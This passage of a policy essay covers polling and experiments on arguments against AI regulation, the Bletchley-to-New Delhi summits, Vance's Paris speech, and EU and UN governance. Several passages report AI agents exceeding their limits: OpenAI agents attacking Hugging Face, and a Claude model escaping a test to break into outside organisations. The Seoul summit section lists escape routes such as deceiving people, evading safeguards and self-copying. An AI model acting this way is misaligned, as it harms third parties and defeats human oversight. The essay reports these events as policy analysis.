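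It is hard to find polls that tell people a delay might mean lost lives or treatments. Gallup's question mentions slower development, which sounds much less serious than a later cure for cancer. There is some evidence, though, that people already believe in the cures. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adults in which a majority agreed that AI would open new possibilities and relieve suffering, and three quarters thought it incapable of making ethical decisions. So telling people about the benefits may not change many minds about rules, because many people who want rules already expect the benefits.

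None of these polls can measure how much a mention of China or of lost benefits changes an answer. They differ in date, sample and wording, and any of these differences might explain the gap between 43% and 80%.

### Experiments on the race argument

The closest experiment on the race argument is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a survey of Americans in 2018. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

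- A senior national security official argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

They then said how far they agreed with two statements: that America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

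The official's argument for staying ahead made little difference to support for either cooperation or more investment in military AI. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but didn't noticeably increase support for cooperation. People also saw less conflict between the two policies than politicians do. Their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other (correlation −0.05).

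This result counts against the idea that mentioning China reliably makes the public want to race. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and all participants, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race. It also measured views on weapons and cooperation, so it can't show whether the race argument reduces support for safety rules.

### Experiments on benefits

Messages about benefits have been tested better. In May 2024, researchers divided about 3,000 Americans into three groups. One group read only a definition of AI. Another also read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The third read a pessimistic article of similar length on the same subjects. The table shows how the articles changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to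 7.

| | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

People who read about the benefits of AI came to view it more favorably, but their support for regulating it did not fall. This suggests that promises of better health care may not persuade the public to oppose rules. However, the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the groups given articles may have contained more careful readers than the group given none.

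Very short messages have much weaker effects. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some people a single sentence for or against AI and gave others none. Support for developing AI was 58% among people given no sentence, 59% among those told that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those warned that it could "spell the end of humanity". This finding is relevant to politicians and executives, who often have time for only a sentence or two.

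*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some people read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician said AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote it. In the pessimistic version, the politician said it would destroy jobs and make work worse, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

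Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A politician's optimistic statement reduced this share by 2.6 percentage points, while a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. A balanced statement, which mentioned both benefits and harms, raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement had a bigger effect on how people reasoned, making them 8.3 points more likely to give pro-market arguments about AI.

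Neither experiment tests the necessity argument, because no participants read that delay leads to deaths. Tests of how the race argument affects support for safety rules are just as hard to find. One experiment could test both arguments. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups. One would read nothing, one a paragraph on how delay postpones cures, one a paragraph on how delay helps China, and one the paragraph on China followed by the best reply to it. Everyone would then say whether they supported a two-week inspection before each release of a powerful model, and whether they supported a one-year pause. With about 1,500 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups.

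Asking about both the pause and the inspection would show whether people respond to the argument or just to the mention of China. Only the pause would use up a six-month lead, so if people follow the reasoning, the paragraph on China should reduce support for the pause much more than support for the inspection. If it reduces both equally, people are probably reacting to the rivalry without considering how each policy would affect the lead. The researchers should also ask again a month later, since people hear the opposing argument in the meantime.

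### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Other critics object to the warnings because they want stricter control of AI companies and think talk of extinction gets in the way. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She points out that the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

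Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which quotes her, adds that no sign of self-improving or strategically misaligned AI had appeared in 60 years of speculation. The present harms are still real, but the danger from such AI has become harder to call imaginary since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

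Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a comparison group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't influence the results.

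The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses, by 0.18 points. If the complaint were right, they should have worried less about these harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

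One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if none of the effects were real. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

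This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. But the participants could rate every danger highly, while legislators and charities have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the experiments do not show whether warnings about extinction affect funding and regulators' attention.

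The American evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Most state AI efforts concern present uses, such as chatbots and automated decisions, and the school bans and the campaigns against data centres went ahead when the warnings were loudest. But none of the four points in the White House accord deals with jobs or surveillance. To show that talk of extinction caused the omission, critics would need evidence that the companies would otherwise have accepted commitments on those subjects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar lack of causal evidence for the claim that extinction talk drives investment in AI. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

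### Why an argument can fail with voters and work on legislators

The race argument is less powerful in Washington than its reputation suggests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* of an "open secret" in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But the ban on state AI laws lost 99 to 1 even though its supporters invoked China. Senators still use the argument far more readily than voters accept it. Abiri reports that when Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulations.

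The best experiment gives little support to the idea that legislators are simply more worried about China than their constituents are. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent about 7,300 state legislators randomly assigned emails about AI, an experiment they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between America and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the organisation that sent the emails. The researchers recorded which legislators clicked on a link or signed up for an online seminar.

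Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to respond than the comparison group. If 10 in 100 would have responded anyway, about 13 would respond after a story. Expert information worked about as well. Stories about ethical harm worked as well as those about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. A click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and members of Congress may respond differently because state legislators have little to do with foreign policy. But the experiment suggests that legislators listen to whoever brings them a good story, which favours companies that can afford to do so regularly.

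Legislators can also ignore public opinion when it is too weak to lose them votes. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% signed one. People who read an optimistic or balanced statement were also about 3 points less willing to sign. A senator who blocks a popular safety bill may therefore hear from the companies it would affect and from very few of its supporters. The midterms showed that voters can punish politicians over AI, but those voters were angry about data centres, which they could see near their homes.

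Distrust of the government also weakens the demand for rules. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, more than trusted either one. People who want regulation but expect politicians to do it badly have less reason to choose a candidate over the issue. Opponents of a bill can then attack the board or agency that would carry it out without opposing regulation itself, as Cruz did with Warner's proposal.

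### Whether reassurance backfires

Companies have a similar problem when they tell people not to worry. About six in ten Americans in Pew's February survey weren't confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. If people distrust a company enough, its reassurance might worry them more than silence would.

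The reception of Zuckerberg's August essay, which promised superintelligence for everyone, looks like an example. In *Why people aren't buying Mark Zuckerberg’s AI future* (2026), three TechCrunch journalists discuss the hostile reaction. Rebecca Bellan thinks people disliked the essay partly "because it's him who's saying it", since he once promised that social media would connect people and delivered "ragebaiting and advertisements". A colleague, Russell Brandom, had called the essay "exactly why people don't like AI". But Kirsten Korosec also objected to the content because she thought it ignored the extreme costs of AI, and an unknown author might have received the same criticism. Technology journalists also aren't typical readers, and nobody measured public opinion before and after the essay.

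Reassurance that people ignore is also easy to mistake for reassurance that backfires. People who think Zuckerberg would call AI safe whether or not it was should stay as worried as before. People should become more worried only if they think a company is more likely to reassure them when something is wrong. Some may well think so, given the tobacco industry's history.

The fictitious politician's optimistic statement slightly reduced the demand for intervention, so the evidence so far doesn't suggest that optimism backfires in general. In the seven-country survey, people who thought AI risky were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms had no significant connection with support.

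Researchers could test whether reassurance from AI developers makes people more worried by showing them the same reassuring paragraph under Zuckerberg's name, a university scientist's name, or no name. They could then compare these readers' worry with that of people who read nothing. The test should also include a warning from Amodei, because people who distrust AI companies may discount their warnings too.

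## What the arguments do to international agreement

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi just over two years later, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Opponents of precaution contributed to this change, but some of it began before Donald Trump returned to office.

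### Four summits

None of the four agreements is binding, but they differ greatly in what governments were willing to say about danger. The table draws on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

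| Summit | Main agenda | Who endorsed the text | Severe risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight |
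| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy and AI in the public interest | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | None. The only risks it mentions are to "information integrity" |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development and wider access | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia | None, apart from a reference to "potential security aspects" |

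Ministers came closest to agreeing on practical limits at the Seoul summit. They described how a model might escape oversight by deceiving people, evading safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

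The companies did more than the governments. In Seoul, 16 of them, including one from China, promised to set their own thresholds for unmanageable risk, according to a UK government press release. METR later counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind. A summit can therefore change what companies do without a law, though companies can later loosen their policies, as Anthropic did.

In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" in a short declaration in which the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Seven months later, the White House took much the same approach in its accord with the AI companies.

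### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vice President Vance spoke at the Paris summit for about 15 minutes. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives the full transcript. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, and then set out four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and America would be the partner of choice for other countries.
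- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

He used three of the main arguments against precaution. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that this new industrial revolution would never happen if regulation deterred people from taking risks. He said governments should ask whom safety rules would benefit when a huge company asks for them. He also said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

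Vance also warned governments thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that America "cannot and will not accept that", and he criticised the EU's privacy law and its rules for online content. He then warned countries tempted by cheap technology from authoritarian states that they would be "chaining" themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. DW notes that Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply the month before, after DeepSeek released its free reasoning model.

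Near the end he added that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window", so he played the danger down without denying it. He gave reasons to oppose regulation, but no reason to think that the harm governments had described at Bletchley was unlikely. He closed by comparing AI to a sabre he had held that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but wonderful tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison is a reasonable way to think about misuse, but it doesn't help with loss of control, the hardest part of the problem, because a sabre never acts against the person holding it.

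His suspicion of large companies was reasonable in general but poorly suited to the circumstances. A month later, OpenAI and Google asked his administration to protect them from state laws.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. The Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), published in the Los Angeles Times, described a widening three-way rift over AI. But Europe's leaders already agreed with part of what Vance said. President Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but he also called for less red tape, according to DW.

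### Two refusals, and what happened a year later

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The US gave no reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes Downing Street denying that it was following the US. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it found the statement too vague.

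A British minister repeated the explanation almost word for word five months later (Twycross (2025), in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*), and it describes the Paris statement fairly. But Britain then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about security and doesn't discuss global governance. If Britain refused to sign in Paris because the statement was vague, it had even more reason not to endorse the New Delhi declaration.

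The clearest difference between the two summits is that the United States signed in New Delhi. The BBC reported that the head of UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. I think American influence is the more likely explanation for Britain's decisions, though two summits can't prove it, and the British government may have decided that a weak text was better than another absence.

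America's change of mind is easier to explain. The Paris signatories had committed themselves to new United Nations bodies on AI, whereas the New Delhi declaration mentions none and stresses respect for national sovereignty.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says it had concentrated on security from the start. In the same article, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,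 which studies the social effects of AI, complains of a pivot away from safety.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, which is why MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

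But the centre also received a new duty, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It had worked with other countries on the dangers of AI, and now it also had to oppose some of their rules. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The examples didn't include AI that evades human oversight, which American ministers had called a severe risk in Seoul a year earlier.

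The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name too, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have kept meeting and have published shared advice on testing, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. The new name doesn't stop scientists from measuring a model's ability to help with a bioweapon. It may do more harm politically, because officials have a harder time arguing for safety rules when their government avoids the word.

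### How one country lowers another's ambition

A speech in one country can change what a government elsewhere expects to happen if it passes a safety law. Suppose, for example, that a law would cost a country $10 billion a year in lost investment. It would prevent an average of $40 billion of harm there if the main AI powers passed similar laws, but only $5 billion if they didn't, because most of the danger comes from developers abroad. If p is the chance that those powers follow, the law is worth passing when 40p + 5(1 − p) is more than 10, which is when p is above about 14%.

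If a powerful ally threatens tariffs that would cost the country another $15 billion, p must be above about 57% for the law to be worth passing. A government that put p at 60% before the threat and 40% afterwards would drop the law, even though it considers AI just as dangerous as before. That would give other governments a new reason to expect that nobody will act.

Britain has experienced the first of these pressures, the fear of losing investment. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The report relied on unnamed sources. Ministers also hadn't settled what the bill would contain, so American pressure may have delayed a bill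 that was already moving slowly.

In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. He was mainly concerned with taxes and online platforms, but a government planning an AI law could expect the same threat.

The belief that rivals won't comply undermines international agreement less visibly. Abiri argues that the logic of the race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", because each government expects the others to keep racing whatever they sign. That expectation may be correct, but it gives governments little reason to negotiate inspections that could show otherwise.

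### The European Union

European companies and politicians have also used the race argument, often with America as the main rival. They have weakened and delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, but the most important rules for frontier models have survived.

In May 2023, while OpenAI was privately lobbying to weaken the EU's draft AI Act, Altman said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France and Germany hoped their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with American companies. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final law applies the strictest ones to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

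In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, refused at first. In November it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. It also proposed to simplify some requirements, especially for smaller companies. The proposed delay had a practical reason as well as a political one, because experts hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply.

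The proposed delay didn't apply to the duties of frontier developers, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can investigate a company and fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales. At Anthropic's August rate of sales, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, about 2,000 times the maximum under California's SB 53. The Commission calculates fines from the previous year's sales, so a fine in 2026 would be much smaller.

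The Office soon had a case to investigate. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and broken into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. It sent formal requests for information about the security of the environments in which models run, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

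On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. It might also help the Commission that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company had meant to test its agents on other people's computers. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, Europe's strictest AI law doesn't cover the tests in which these agents did their damage. Legislators could correct that, but they would have to reopen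 the law while companies are asking them to weaken it.

Europe's leaders are also trying to speed up. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described plans for seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion. She also said, according to Xinhua, that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The Commission may hesitate to fine American companies if it wants them to build in Europe, even though investment and enforcement are compatible in principle. A European company that becomes a frontier developer will have the same reasons to oppose the rules as OpenAI had in 2023.

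### The United Nations

The summits left out much of the world. A UN advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none. That September, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create two bodies open to everyone.

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks each year. It may not recommend policies or study military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

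The United States objected anyway. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The cost of regulation can't explain this objection, because a summary of evidence doesn't slow any company down. American officials may have feared that the panel would be a first step towards global rules. That fear is understandable, but the panel might also find that some dangers are smaller than people think, which would help opponents of such rules.

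A shared scientific report can make it harder for a government to say that the danger is imaginary, though it can't make anyone comply with an agreement. Governments without their own AI experts would also no longer have to rely on what American or Chinese companies tell them.

### What poorer countries want

For many poorer countries, being left out of AI is a more immediate danger than losing control of it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-hosted the Paris summit, said there that governance was also about ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion AI fund. India then hosted the first of the large summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

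A country with few doctors has good reason to want AI that can help its nurses. If rich countries restrict AI in the name of safety, they may keep the benefits for themselves. Poorer countries have had similar experiences with other technologies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines.

The objection is weak against an inspection inside a frontier developer, because the inspection hardly affects a clinic in Kenya. It is strongest against a ban on open models, which people can run and adapt without paying an American company.

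The race with China has threatened access too. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy, largely to keep them from reaching China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. So a government that cares mostly about access should be wary of both the race argument and safety rules.

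Poorer countries that want access to AI have also acknowledged severe risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including its warning of catastrophe. Their hospitals and banks often have less money to defend themselves against hackers than those in rich countries. Rich countries could offer them computing power, training and cheap access to models in return for their support for safety rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, combining limits on weapons with a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology.

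### The case for the later summits

Defenders of the later summits argue that the early ones were too narrow. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the early summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's attention to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. On this view, ministers from countries with unreliable electricity had little reason to attend a meeting about superintelligence, but more reason to attend one with a wider agenda.

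The numbers support them. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations, slightly more than the embassy's list. The United States and China both signed, which hadn't happened in Seoul or Paris. Governments that meet regularly also get to know one another, which could matter in a crisis.

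But a wider agenda doesn't require silence about severe risk. Leaders at Bletchley also discussed health, education, food security and help for developing countries, and they still described the potential for catastrophe. The newcomers don't obviously explain the change either. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and its warning in 2023, all except Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list of countries that endorsed the 2026 New Delhi text, which omits the warning.

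The number of signatures also matters less for some purposes than for others. Sharing the benefits of AI requires as many countries as possible. A limit on frontier training could begin with the few countries that have frontier developers or make the most advanced chips. More countries would have to join later, because developers might otherwise move their data centres outside the agreement. An agreement between America and China would do more to slow the race than one signed by 80 countries that aren't in the race.

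### What rhetoric doesn't explain

Several of these changes would probably have happened without Vance's speech. In May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen a broader theme by then. Diplomats had also drafted the Paris statement before Vance spoke. They may have softened it in the hope that the United States would sign, but it didn't.

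Europe's mood also began to change earlier. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that complicated regulation was holding back European technology companies. On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it was dropping a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. It must have decided this before it heard him, and it said it was dropping the law because member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree.

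Elections mattered more than any single speech. President Biden's government signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Most Americans didn't base their 2024 vote on AI policy. But the arguments may have influenced what the new government did, since Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump that summer partly because of his approach to technology.

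The difficulty of verification is the best alternative explanation for the lack of binding limits. Nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Even governments that took every warning seriously might refuse to limit their own developers without a way to check that other governments were limiting theirs.

The difficulty of verification doesn't explain why the warnings disappeared as well. Governments that couldn't verify a limit could still have repeated that the danger was serious and paid for research into ways of checking. They don't need to inspect foreign data centres to sign a statement about catastrophic harm, and 28 governments signed one in 2023.
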